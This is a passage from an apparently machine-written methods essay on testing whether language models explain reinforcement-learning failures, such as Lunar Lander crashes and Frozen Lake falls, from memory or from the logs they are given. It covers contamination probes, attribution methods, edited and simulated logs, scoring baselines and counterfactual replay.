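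These tests need changes to work for an environment. A new Lunar Lander log isn't in any model's training text, so even a model that had memorised the entire source code would fail to complete its rows. But a model could have memorised the documentation, the constants in the code and the fixed maps. A researcher could show it the first half of a paragraph from the documentation and ask for the rest, or have it pick the real scoring formula from five versions with different numbers. Running the same tests on newly written documentation for an unpublished environment would show how well a model does by guessing.

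Asking a model to predict the next state, with no history in the prompt, is a weaker test. A model can estimate the lander's next position from its velocity without knowing the environment, so only correct predictions of less obvious effects, such as how much one firing of a side engine changes the spin, would be evidence of prior knowledge. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge, because the models in Lu and colleagues' study often got the next state wrong even when given the equations.

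The weakest version of the test is to ask the model for any example of the task. *Task Contamination* (2023) counted a model as exposed to a task if the model could write training examples for it, even if they didn't match real ones. By that standard, nearly any model trained on text about Lunar Lander would count as exposed, and so might one that makes up a convincing log.

### Recognising a disguised environment

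For a disguised log, the obvious question is "Which environment does this come from?" But a model may answer "Lunar Lander" simply because it is the best-known environment with numbers in it. The researcher therefore needs decoys, such as logs from a little-known task that also has eight values, four actions and a large penalty at the end. A simple score is then

$$R = P(\text{“Lunar Lander”} \mid \text{lander log}) - P(\text{“Lunar Lander”} \mid \text{decoy log}).$$

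A model that names Lunar Lander for 90% of the lander logs and 85% of the decoys scores only 0.05, the difference between the two rates, so it has hardly recognised anything. The question of which environment produced the log should go in a separate conversation, because it might otherwise prompt the model to identify the environment before explaining the crash.

Whether a model recognizes an environment probably depends a lot on labels. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), earlier research found effects of prior exposure in tables with strong cues to their meaning, such as descriptive column names. The same probably holds for a log that keeps labels such as "left_leg_contact".

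However, anonymous names can lead a model to recognize the environment they were meant to hide. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, Blocksworld puzzles under many sets of names. When the names were random strings such as "tltezi" and "jchntg", the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back. It needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 under other names, and solved 65% of the puzzles, more than with any other replacement names. The researchers suspect that a version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data.

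So a model can also memorize the disguise. The same could happen to an obfuscated Lunar Lander prompt once a study publishes it, so later studies would do better to generate new names each time. Searching the model's reasoning text for the environment's name can also help, and unusually short reasoning text may be a sign that the model recognized the environment.

### Knowing without using

Even a perfect probe would measure only what a model knows, not whether it uses that knowledge. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, included ten questions about specific situations in the games. GPT-4o's answers to three of them showed signs of prior knowledge mixed with invented details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no prior knowledge but played better. In one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it.

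Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to estimate how much of a tax-law benchmark each model had seen. Gemini 3 Pro had seen an estimated 90% and answered 95% of the legal questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 had seen about 30% and answered 86% correctly. Prior exposure may have helped Gemini 3 Pro, but it is also newer. When the models only translated each case into a logic program, which then computed the answer, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% and Claude Sonnet 4, which had low exposure, scored 84%.

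A model's memory may also agree with the record. In Six and colleagues' block-stacking task, 8 of 10 runs ended their offline revisions with exactly the right conventions, which the task description had left out. Six and colleagues don't count this as learning from the data, because the model may have favoured those conventions from the start. Asking it for the rules before it saw any trajectories could have shown whether it did. Similarly, asking a model to explain failures before it sees a log would show which causes it names without that evidence.

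### Searching the training text

If a model's training text is public, a researcher can check whether parts of an explanation appear in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

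The tool first finds every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word somewhere in the training text and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence. To find matches quickly, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. The tool then keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their individual words are. For an answer of $L$ tokens, it keeps $0.05L$ stretches, rounded up, so a 200-token explanation would yield ten. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they fit the prompt and the answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

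Suppose the tool found "the lander came down too fast" in an online tutorial. The model could have learned the phrase there or from another document, or it could have read the velocity in the log and described it in ordinary English. The match shows only that the phrase was available to the model. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, and the documents are not always closely related to it. In an early test, a human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.90 out of 3.

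The lack of a match is also weak evidence that the model didn't rely on memory. An exact search for the tutorial's wording would miss "The craft descended with excessive speed", which gives the same stock cause. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell roughly 30 to 45 points behind in ranking the true source near the top. Obfuscated prompts create the same problem, because no tutorial describes a failure caused by "action C".

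Most models' training text can't be searched because it isn't public. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had disclosed its training text. None of the three models in the lander study has a public training corpus either, so a search would require repeating that study with a model that does, such as OLMo.

Finding the documents that caused an output is a harder problem. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test for methods that try to do this. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the facts that it gets right only afterwards, and check whether a method can trace each fact back to the abstracts that express it. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that estimate the influence of individual documents require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

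But the design of that test would work well for failure explanations. A researcher could invent an environment, write documentation that describes its typical failures, and train one copy of an open model on this text while leaving another unchanged. Both copies would then explain the same failures from the same logs. Any consistent difference between their explanations would come from the added text, which would be much stronger evidence that the model used what it learned in training than a matching phrase is.

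### Inside QwQ-32B

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined what happens inside QwQ-32B when familiar actions have unfamiliar names. With the ordinary names, the model solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles. With new names, the results varied widely:

| New names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
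| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

The researchers conclude that the usual meanings of words are harder for the model to ignore when the words already belong together. Gardening and legal terms fit this explanation, but cooking terms fit it less well. Nonsense words also fit it less well, because they have no usual meaning to ignore, yet the model did worse with them than with "attack" and "feast". Usual meanings are therefore probably one of several obstacles.

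A language model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, at each of its layers. The researchers collected the vectors for each action at regular points in the model's reasoning and averaged them. They then subtracted the average over all actions to isolate what is distinctive about each one. Early on, the vector for "attack", which was one of the names used for "pick up", had little in common with the vectors for that action's other names. Vectors for the same action under different names grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, while those for different actions moved apart.

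The model seems to work out the shared vector as it reasons, rather than recognise Blocksworld and recall its usual meaning of "pick up", because the vectors from ordinary Blocksworld puzzles also started out unlike the shared ones and became more similar during reasoning. The model that QwQ-32B was built from showed much the same change when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, so this ability doesn't come only from reasoning training.

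To test whether these vectors matter, the researchers changed them while the model was working, a technique called steering. They took late vectors from 40 solved puzzles and mixed them into the model's early reasoning on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action's name appeared, they replaced its vector $h$ with

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v,$$

where $v$ is the late vector for that action, and then rescaled $h'$ to the length of $h$. They did the same for the words that describe the state of the blocks.

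Accuracy on puzzles with the "attack" names rose from 33% to 43% or 44%, but only at the best of four layers. Averaged over 14 sets of names, the statistically significant gains were 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Random vectors at the same layer (20) lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The *p*-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, which is modest evidence given that the researchers tried several layers and two kinds of vector.

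Subtracting the late vectors lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. But in a smaller test, adding mismatched vectors in the later layers, such as the one for "stack" in place of "pick up", helped about as much as adding the right ones. The researchers can't fully explain this, but it suggests that part of the benefit comes from something the vectors share rather than from what they encode about each action.

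Even random noise improved accuracy in the first ten layers, which is the result most relevant to memory. The researchers suggest that noise disrupts the words' usual meanings, which had been interfering with the rules in the prompt. If so, stored knowledge was conflicting with the prompt, and this conflict can be observed inside the model. Something similar could happen when a lander log contains the word "crash", which the model associates with excessive speed, but the numbers show a tilt.

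The study shows that a model can build up the meaning of a renamed action as it reasons. But it covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, and its prompts included all the rules, which a lander log doesn't. Researchers don't yet know whether models also build up meanings this way when they explain a failure, and they can only study this in models whose weights they can download, which excludes GPT-5.

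### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Prompt attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to the output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time. If $x$ is the prompt, $x_{-j}$ the prompt without part $j$, and $e$ the explanation, the score of part $j$ is

$$a_j = \log p(e \mid x) - \log p(e \mid x_{-j}).$$

If a part has a large score, the explanation becomes much less likely without it. ContextCite instead deletes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, without deleting anything.

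To test an explanation of a lander crash, a researcher could delete the name "Lunar Lander" from the prompt, then separately delete the log, and measure how much each deletion lowers the probability of the stated cause. If deleting the name lowers it a lot and deleting the log hardly changes it, the cause probably came from memory. She should measure the probability of only the words that state the cause, because any number copied from the log will seem to depend on the log.

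Deleting the whole angle column, along with the angular velocity, would be a better test than deleting single rows. The rows before and after a deleted row contain almost the same values, so every row would get a score near zero even if the model depended heavily on the growing tilt.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, compared these methods on records of language-model agents, such as customer-service assistants. Each test question asked where one aspect of an action came from, for example which earlier step had supplied a reservation number. Small open models did the attribution, and the table shows how often each method ranked the right step first:

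| Small model | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | New gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 38% | 32% | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 34% | 54% |

The new method compares the action with an alternative that leaves out the aspect in question, and gives more weight to words related to the question. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while ContextCite needs 64 forward passes. A system that combined all three small models found the right step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model.

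These scores measure whether a method finds the step that human-checked labels identify as the source. They don't measure what the acting model used, because a separate small model does the attribution, and Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that they don't trace the acting model's internal computation. This matters for failure explanations because an attribution method may correctly identify the angle column as the source for "it tipped over" even if the model that wrote the explanation never used that column.

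Leave-one-out avoids this problem when a researcher runs it on the explaining model itself. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, she can generate many explanations with and without the angle column and compare how often the two sets give the tilt as the cause. But a missing column makes the log an odd prompt, and the model may react to the gap itself. Replacing the angles with those from a different crash would avoid that.

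## What happens to the explanation when the record itself is changed?

A researcher can edit the log to show a different cause, keep the environment's name and the question the same, and compare the model's explanations before and after the edit. An explanation based on the log will change, while one recalled from memory will stay the same. Renaming instead changes the words and keeps the cause the same.

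Nobody appears to have published such a test for explanations of reinforcement learning failures. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues varied the prompt but kept the same crashes and the same physics. The evidence comes instead from computer code, from game-playing agents, and from research on how models explain their own decisions. There are at least five changes worth making:

| Test | Procedure | Result if the model recalls | Result if the explanation is grounded |
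|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the record | Ask for the cause without the log | Same answers, equally often correct | A refusal or a guess, less often correct |
| Swap the record | Use the log of a crash with another cause | Same cause as before | The new log's cause |
| Edit the record | Change the steps that carry the cause | Same cause as before | The cause in the edited steps |
| Change the dynamics | Weaken an engine or exchange the side thrusters, then log new crashes | The usual cause, now wrong | The effect of the altered engine |
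| Plant a fault | Add a known bad rule to the policy, then log its crashes | The usual cause | The effect of the bad rule |

### Taking the log away or exchanging it

Removing the log doesn't change the explanation given by a model that relies only on memory. But a careful model that has to answer without the log will also name the most common cause, so a stock answer isn't a fault in this test. The answer does show the researcher which cause the model expects. She can then pick out crashes that had a different cause, for which the log and the model's memory support different explanations.

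A researcher who swaps the logs has to remove every trace of the original log from the prompt. For example, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' Lunar Lander prompt ends with the total reward, −250.42, which is a clue to how badly the flight went. If that line stays in, it contradicts the new log.

If a swap replaces everything about the first crash, it amounts to asking the model about a second one. The test is to compare the two answers. If the crashes had different causes and the model writes "it came down too fast" both times, at least one answer is wrong.

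### Editing the steps that matter

A swap changes hundreds of numbers at once, while an edit can change only the ones relevant to the cause. In the crash that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print, the craft ends up tilted by 118 degrees. A researcher could change the angles so that the craft stays nearly upright and the vertical velocities so that it hits the ground hard. An explanation based on the record should then give speed as the cause instead of tilt.

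Some answers will change anyway, because models vary from run to run. The researcher therefore also needs a harmless edit, such as moving the craft slightly sideways while keeping it over the pad. The score is then

$$E = P(\text{new cause} \mid \text{edited cause}) - P(\text{new cause} \mid \text{harmless edit}).$$

Researchers use similar tests on models' explanations of their own decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one factor in a prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation passes if the two agree. For a crash, the stated cause can take the place of the decision, and the figures quoted from the log can take the place of the mention:

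| | Explanation cites the edited figure | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause changes | The figure mattered, and the reader can see that it did | The figure mattered, but the reader can't tell |
| Stated cause stays the same | The figure may be decoration | The figure probably played no part |

A model might explain a failed landing by writing "The lander came down too fast, with a vertical velocity of −0.255". If a researcher changes the figure in the record to −0.02 and the model then writes "too fast, with a vertical velocity of −0.02", it generated the cause first and copied the number from the record afterwards.

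Passing the test is still indirect evidence, because the test can't observe the model's internal computation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses visible influence as a proxy for it.

The researcher could also ask the model to write the edit: "What would have to be different in this log for you to blame speed?" *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds edits of this kind unreliable in classification tasks. It tests each edit in a new conversation, since the model's original prediction could bias the second answer if it were still in the prompt. The same precaution makes sense for all five tests.

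A model could also cheat by rewriting the whole log. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore scores both whether an edit changes the model's answer and how close it stays to the original. It also measures how much the edit overlaps with the evidence human annotators marked as relevant. For a crash, annotators could mark the rows where they think the flight went wrong.

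### Logs of impossible flights

One objection to editing the log is that it may then describe a physically impossible flight. In the last row of the printed crash, the craft is turning at about 4.1 radians per second, or 0.08 radians per step. Changing only the final angle, from 2.060 to 0.1, makes the craft seem to swing back by almost 1.9 radians in one step, a fiftieth of a second. That is more than twenty times as far as it would turn at the recorded rate, and in the opposite direction.

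Lowering every angle by the same amount removes the jump, but then the main engine appears to push the craft in directions that don't match its tilt. The rewards no longer match the angles either, since they depend on the tilt.

A model may fall back on the usual causes because the numbers make no sense, which would look like recall even if the model reads ordinary logs carefully. It may instead point out that the angle jumps. This answer names no cause, but it is good evidence that the model read the log, so it needs its own category.

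Re-running the simulator avoids the problem. The researcher restores the craft's state some way before the crash, changes its spin or speed, and lets the simulator calculate the rest, so every later row obeys the physics. She can replay the logged actions, although the policy might not have chosen them in the new situation. She can also let the policy choose again, but it may save the craft and leave no failure to explain. She would then have to try several starting states until one produced the crash she wanted.

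She loses precision because a simulated flight differs from the original in nearly every number, so she can't trace a changed answer to one column. An explanation that tracks the cause in both edited and simulated logs would be the most convincing. If the two kinds of log give different results, the simulated logs should count for more, because developers will only paste in logs of flights that happened.

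### Changing the rules of the environment

Frozen Lake makes these tests easy because each step has so few possible outcomes. In the printed failure, the agent stands on the left edge with a hole to its right, chooses "right" and falls in. Now move that hole to the tile below the agent. The agent chooses "right" again, slips downwards and falls in. The chance of falling in on the next step becomes:

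| Action | Hole to the right | Hole below |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1/3 |
| Down | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Up | 1/3 | 0 |

The safe action changes from "left" to "up". A model that has memorized the standard map may still write that the agent walked into the hole on its right, even though the prompt contains the new map.

An even smaller change leaves the log unchanged and adds one sentence to the prompt, either "the ice is slippery" or "the ice is not slippery". The advice "it should have gone down" is right only if the ice isn't slippery, so a model that gives it both times isn't using the rule. Gross and Spieker's method would suit this test because their program can recalculate the correct answers whenever the rules change.

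Testing this in Lunar Lander requires changing the physics. *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes versions with random forces, noisy observations and random engine failures. With engine failures, the lander flew more erratically, and agents retrained for the new conditions earned more reward than an agent trained only on the ordinary physics. The agent that wasn't retrained could supply crashes caused by the altered physics.

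Weakening the main engine is a good test only if even full thrust can't overcome gravity. In that case, firing earlier wouldn't have helped, and the evidence is in the log, where the craft keeps speeding up with the engine on. If the engine can still slow the craft, "the agent fired too late" may remain the correct explanation.

Swapping the two side thrusters causes a subtler failure. When the craft tilts, the policy fires the engine that used to right it, which tilts it further, and the policy fires again. The explanation "It lost control of its tilt" is true but leaves out that every correction made the tilt worse, which an attentive reader of the log would notice.

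A model that fails this test may be reciting a stock cause, or it may be reading the log but applying remembered rules to it. The researcher can tell which by stating the new rule in the prompt. If the model then gives the right cause, it had been applying the wrong rules to the log. If it still gives the usual cause, it is using neither the log nor the prompt.

*The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail* (2023) found that language models failed to write correct code, even simple code, when the names of standard Python functions were swapped. Some became more confident in their wrong predictions as they increased in size. Those models are now very old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger model will notice swapped thrusters.

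### Moved holes and weaker engines

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, altered both Frozen Lake and MountainCar to study a different kind of memory, the notes that their language model agents store on past attempts and read before each move. They didn't test the agents' memory from training or ask the agents for explanations.

GLOVE is a system for keeping the notes up to date. When an action's result doesn't match the notes, GLOVE repeats the action several times and replaces the old notes with what it observes. Yin and Du moved the holes in Frozen Lake twice and reduced the engine's force in MountainCar. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts with GPT-4o.

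| Agent | Frozen Lake | First change | Second change | MountainCar | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0% | 5% | 0% | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Notes | 85% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Notes with GLOVE | 80% | 75% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Moving the holes made the notes useless. The same change would also work well as a test of failure explanations, because it changes the right answer. Weakening the engine in MountainCar wouldn't work well, because the stock explanation of a failure there is too little momentum, which is still right when a weaker engine makes momentum matter even more.

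A stronger engine would be a better test. The slope lowers the car's velocity by up to 0.0025 at each step, so an engine that raised it by 0.003 instead of 0.001 could drive the car straight up the right-hand hill. If the agent still ran out of time, something other than a lack of momentum would have to explain the failure.

Yin and Du also swapped the values of the two goals (1.0 and 0.5) in a Frozen Lake map without changing its layout. An agent with ordinary notes scored 47.5 before the change and 50 after it, while GLOVE reached 97.5. A failure in this version would be a good test because the agent reaches the wrong goal instead of falling into a hole, and only the rewards can show that the goal was wrong.

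A change that never shows up in the log can't affect the explanation. One of Yin and Du's comparison agents, which used Qwen3-30B and kept only the latest note for each situation, had learned that moving down at a certain point led into a hole. After the second change, moving down there was safe, but the agent never tried it in 381 moves, so its notes stayed wrong. Similarly, if a lander never fires its side thrusters, its log contains no evidence that someone swapped them, so an explainer that misses the swap hasn't made a mistake.

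### A policy with a known fault

The researcher can also damage the policy and leave the environment unchanged. She might take a policy that usually lands safely and add the rule "if the craft leans by more than 0.4 radians, fire the main engine". The crashes will look like ordinary losses of control, and a model working from memory will probably blame tilt or speed. An explanation based on the record would mention that the agent stops using its side engines once the craft leans. The researcher can check that the rule caused the crash by flying again with the rule switched off.

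Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider a policy's quality mostly irrelevant to how well a language model can explain the policy's failures. That is reasonable when the model only has to explain what happened in the last 50 steps, but not when it has to explain what the policy does wrong, since a good policy in a hopeless position and a bad one in an easy position can crash in much the same way.

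Real programming mistakes would be more natural than an added rule. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) classifies the faults that developers introduce when they implement these algorithms, so it is a useful source of mistakes to plant. But a bug in the training program may only produce a generally poor policy. Nobody could then identify the bug from one crash, so a model that fails to name it isn't necessarily relying on memory. For the test to be fair, the question should be about how the fault affects the agent's behaviour, and that effect should be visible in the log.

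Planted faults may also be too easy to detect. In Belouadah and colleagues' study, the LLM judges caught planted mistakes more often than natural ones. A rule that takes over at a fixed angle is probably easier to spot than the mistakes a policy makes after normal training.

### When 65% correct means little

To score these tests, a researcher needs a fixed list of causes, so that a person or program can match each explanation to one of them. The list has to distinguish the stock explanation from the right one. With swapped thrusters, for example, both could be labeled "tilt", so the list needs separate entries for "fired the wrong engine" and "the engine pushed the wrong way".

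The score then needs two baselines. One is the model's accuracy without the log, $A_{\text{none}}$. The other is the accuracy of always naming the commonest cause, $A_{\text{common}}$. What the log adds is at most

$$G = A_{\text{log}} - \max(A_{\text{none}},\ A_{\text{common}}).$$

Both baselines are necessary because a model might attribute crashes to speed when it has no log, and to tilt whenever the log includes a column of angles, whatever the angles are. If tilt is the most common cause, adding the log will make the model's accuracy jump, even though its explanations don't depend on what happened in any particular crash.

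Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 crashes, 60 come from tilt, 25 from speed and 15 from drifting off the side of the screen. Two models each get 65 right when they have the log:

| Cause (invented data) | Crashes | Always "tilt" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 60 | 60 | 57 | 39 |
| Speed | 25 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Drift | 15 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total correct | 100 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

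With a score of 65%, $G$ is at most 5 points, because the word "tilt" alone scores 60%. With 100 crashes, the margin of error on 65% is about 9 points either way, so the 5 points could be luck.

The total also doesn't show how the models differ. Model A outputs "tilt" nearly every time and gets only a fifth of the crashes with other causes right. Model B makes more mistakes on tilt but does about equally well on all three causes. If each cause counts equally, Model A scores 45% and Model B 65%, compared with 33% for giving "tilt" as the answer every time.

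Scoring the models on pairs of crashes separates them further. Pairing each of the 60 tilt crashes with each of the 25 speed crashes gives 1,500 pairs. Model A gets both crashes right in 57 × 5 = 285 pairs (19%), and Model B in 39 × 16 = 624 (42%). Always answering "tilt" would get no pairs right, and guessing at random among the three causes would get 11%. The share of correct pairs is therefore a much better main figure to report than accuracy.

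The choice of crashes also matters. Gross and Spieker deliberately include decoys. For example, when they ask which of two states every successful run must pass through, the wrong option is a state that lies on many routes. A lander that descends rather quickly but crashes because of its tilt would be a similar decoy. Gross and Spieker also allow for repeating each question, and tests of failure explanations need this just as much.

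### Familiar or hidden name, usual or altered dynamics

Altered dynamics become more informative when the researcher also hides the environment's name in half of the prompts. This gives four conditions:

| | Usual dynamics | Altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Memory and the log lead to the same answer, so a high score shows little | Memory leads to the wrong answer, so a high score means that the model used the log |
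| **Hidden name** | A low score may come from lost recall, lost meaning or a harder task | Memory has little to work with, so the score shows how hard these crashes are to explain from the log |

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' experiment covers only the left-hand column. *ALIAS* (2026) illustrates why that isn't enough. There, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how computer systems behave. Renaming lowered its correctness by about a third, which would count as memorisation under a standard test. But the loss was concentrated in 78 tasks whose descriptions left out a name that the answer had to contain. The model could sometimes guess the original name. Renaming replaced it with a random string that nobody could guess, and the model failed all 14 of these tasks that it had passed before.

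On the 33 tasks that stated every name, the score fell by 7.3 points, though the true drop could be zero. *ALIAS* also measured a drop of 9.8 points on tasks that a model hadn't seen in training and so couldn't have memorised. A lower score in the bottom-left condition is therefore weak evidence of recall.

With all four conditions, the researcher can compare how much the altered dynamics cost under each name. If $F$ is accuracy with the familiar name, $H$ is accuracy with the hidden name, and the subscripts stand for usual and altered dynamics, the comparison is

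$$I = (F_u - F_a) - (H_u - H_a).$$

Two more invented models show how to use it:

| Invented data | $F_u$ | $F_a$ | $H_u$ | $H_a$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 40% | 65% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model D | 80% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 0 |

Under the usual dynamics, both models score 15 points lower without the name, so the left-hand column doesn't distinguish them. Under the altered dynamics, Model C does better without the name, so the words "Lunar Lander" were leading it towards the wrong cause. Model D does better with the name in both cases, probably because the name helps it interpret the numbers.

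The comparison between $F_a$ and $H_a$ is the most trustworthy part of the design, because both use the same logs. Comparisons between the columns are less reliable, because crashes under altered dynamics may be harder to explain than ordinary ones. And if the model recognises the lander even with its name hidden, the bottom row measures the same thing as the top row.

Yin and Du found something like Model C's pattern in an agent with stored notes. In a shopping task, they changed the meaning of "warm color" from yellow to red without telling the agent. After the change, the agent with ordinary notes, which were now outdated, fell from 100 points to 75, below the 87.5 scored by the agent without notes.

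### Old outputs for new inputs

In the closest experiment, from 2025, researchers asked language models to work out the outputs of programs from two benchmarks, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. Both benchmarks are public, and the models could have memorised some outputs along with the code, so the researchers had GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs. A model that relied on memory might then give the old output instead of working out the new one.

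They also renamed everything in the programs. One version used strings that are hard to tell apart, such as long rows of ones. Another used misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the number of old outputs that each model returned on LiveCodeBench, and its accuracy on the original inputs:

| Model | Old outputs, original names | Old outputs, lookalike names | Old outputs, misleading names | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, lookalike names | Accuracy, misleading names |
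|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 | 82.9% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 | 80.2% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 97.2% |

GPT-4o returned the old output for about 14% of the 96 LiveCodeBench programs when they had the original names. The share was 5% with lookalike names and 2% with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the shares were 9%, 5% and 3%. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as "True" and "False". On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 returned two old outputs with the original names and none with the other names.

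The researchers consider the probability of a chance match negligible. That is fair for random guesses, but models' mistakes aren't random. A model may wrongly return an empty list or a zero, which may happen to be the old output. A better baseline would be how often the model wrongly returns the output for a third input that has never been published. If it did so as often as it returned the old output, the matches wouldn't be evidence of memory. But ordinary mistakes can't easily explain why the old outputs became rarer under lookalike names, since GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick made more mistakes with those names.

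Changes in accuracy also didn't reliably show whether a model was relying on memory. Misleading names barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy but removed most of the old outputs, so the model had used the names to recall those outputs but hadn't needed them to follow the program. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell 7.5 points with lookalike names, although it never returned an old output on LiveCodeBench. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might therefore have suspected DeepSeek V3 of memorisation, and if she had used only misleading names, she would have concluded that GPT-4o wasn't relying on memory.

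This is a strong argument for counting how often a model explains a failure with the usual cause when that cause is wrong, instead of relying on the fall in accuracy. The count is harder to get right than it is for code, where the old output is an exact string, because "too fast" can be a recalled answer, a misreading of the log or a true statement about a secondary problem. The researcher would need to know how often the model gives speed as the cause of comparable crashes in an unpublished environment.

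Models may also turn out not to rely much on memory. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) compared how 8 open models handled new inputs and data they had probably seen in training, across 19 code benchmarks. All the models showed an unexpectedly small advantage from memorisation on two of these, the bug collection Defects4J and the vulnerability collection CVEFixes, even though researchers had often suspected that both had leaked into training data. Lunar Lander's fame is likewise a reason to run these tests, but we can't predict the results from it.

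## How can a stated cause be checked against the real one?

The log of a failure shows what the agent did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To find the real cause, a researcher can use a simulator to return the agent to its state before a suspect action, make it do something else, and count how often it still fails.

### Replaying a failure with a different action

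Suppose the agent was in state $s_t$ at step $t$ of a failed episode and took action $a_t$. Let $P_\pi(F \mid s_t, a)$ be the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and its policy $\pi$ picks all later actions. The effect of replacing $a_t$ with another action $a'$ is then

$$\Delta_t(a') = P_\pi(F \mid s_t, a_t) - P_\pi(F \mid s_t, a').$$

If the agent fails 90% of the time after its original action and 20% of the time after a different action replaces it, the effect of the replacement is 70 percentage points. A step is decisive if at least one replacement has a large effect. An episode may have no decisive step, for example because the agent was unlucky or its position was hopeless from the start.

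The researcher estimates both probabilities by running the rest of the episode $n$ times with each action. If the observed failure rates are $p$ and $p'$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + p'(1-p')}{n}},$$

which is at most 4.4 points for $n = 1{,}000$. A 50-step log with three alternatives per step requires 150 comparisons, and the largest of 150 estimates will usually be too large by luck. The researcher should therefore test the winning step again with new runs.

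A decisive step is different from a point of no return. *PIVOT* (2026), a training method for agents that see their task as images, has a language model read failed Frozen Lake episodes and find the point of no return, the first step after which the agent can no longer reach the goal in its remaining steps. On slippery ice, an agent can still reach the goal until it falls or has almost run out of steps, so the point of no return would nearly always be the fall itself, even if the mistake came much earlier.

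### Two falls on the same map

Frozen Lake is small enough to calculate these probabilities exactly. The standard map, with S for start, F for frozen, H for hole and G for goal, is:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

Under Gymnasium's default slipping rule, each action can move the agent in three directions with equal probability. Let $V(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from tile $s$, with $V = 1$ at the goal and $V = 0$ in a hole. For every other tile,

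$$V(s) = \max_a \tfrac{1}{3}\big(V(s_1) + V(s_2) + V(s_3)\big),$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three tiles on which action $a$ may leave the agent. Solving these equations gives 14/17, or 82%, from the start. (This ignores the limit of 100 steps, which lowers the success rates.) Gross and Spieker calculate the same kind of values with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events.

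In the failure that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print, the agent stands at the left edge of the second row, presses "right" and falls into the hole beside it. Compare this with an agent that stands between the two holes in the same row, presses "left" and falls into the left one:

| Position | Action | Falls at once | Fails eventually, with best play afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | Left | 0 | 3/17 (18%) |
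| Left edge | Right, up or down | 1/3 | 23/51 (45%) |
| Between the holes | Left or right | 1/3 | 8/17 (47%) |
| Between the holes | Up | 2/3 | 37/51 (73%) |
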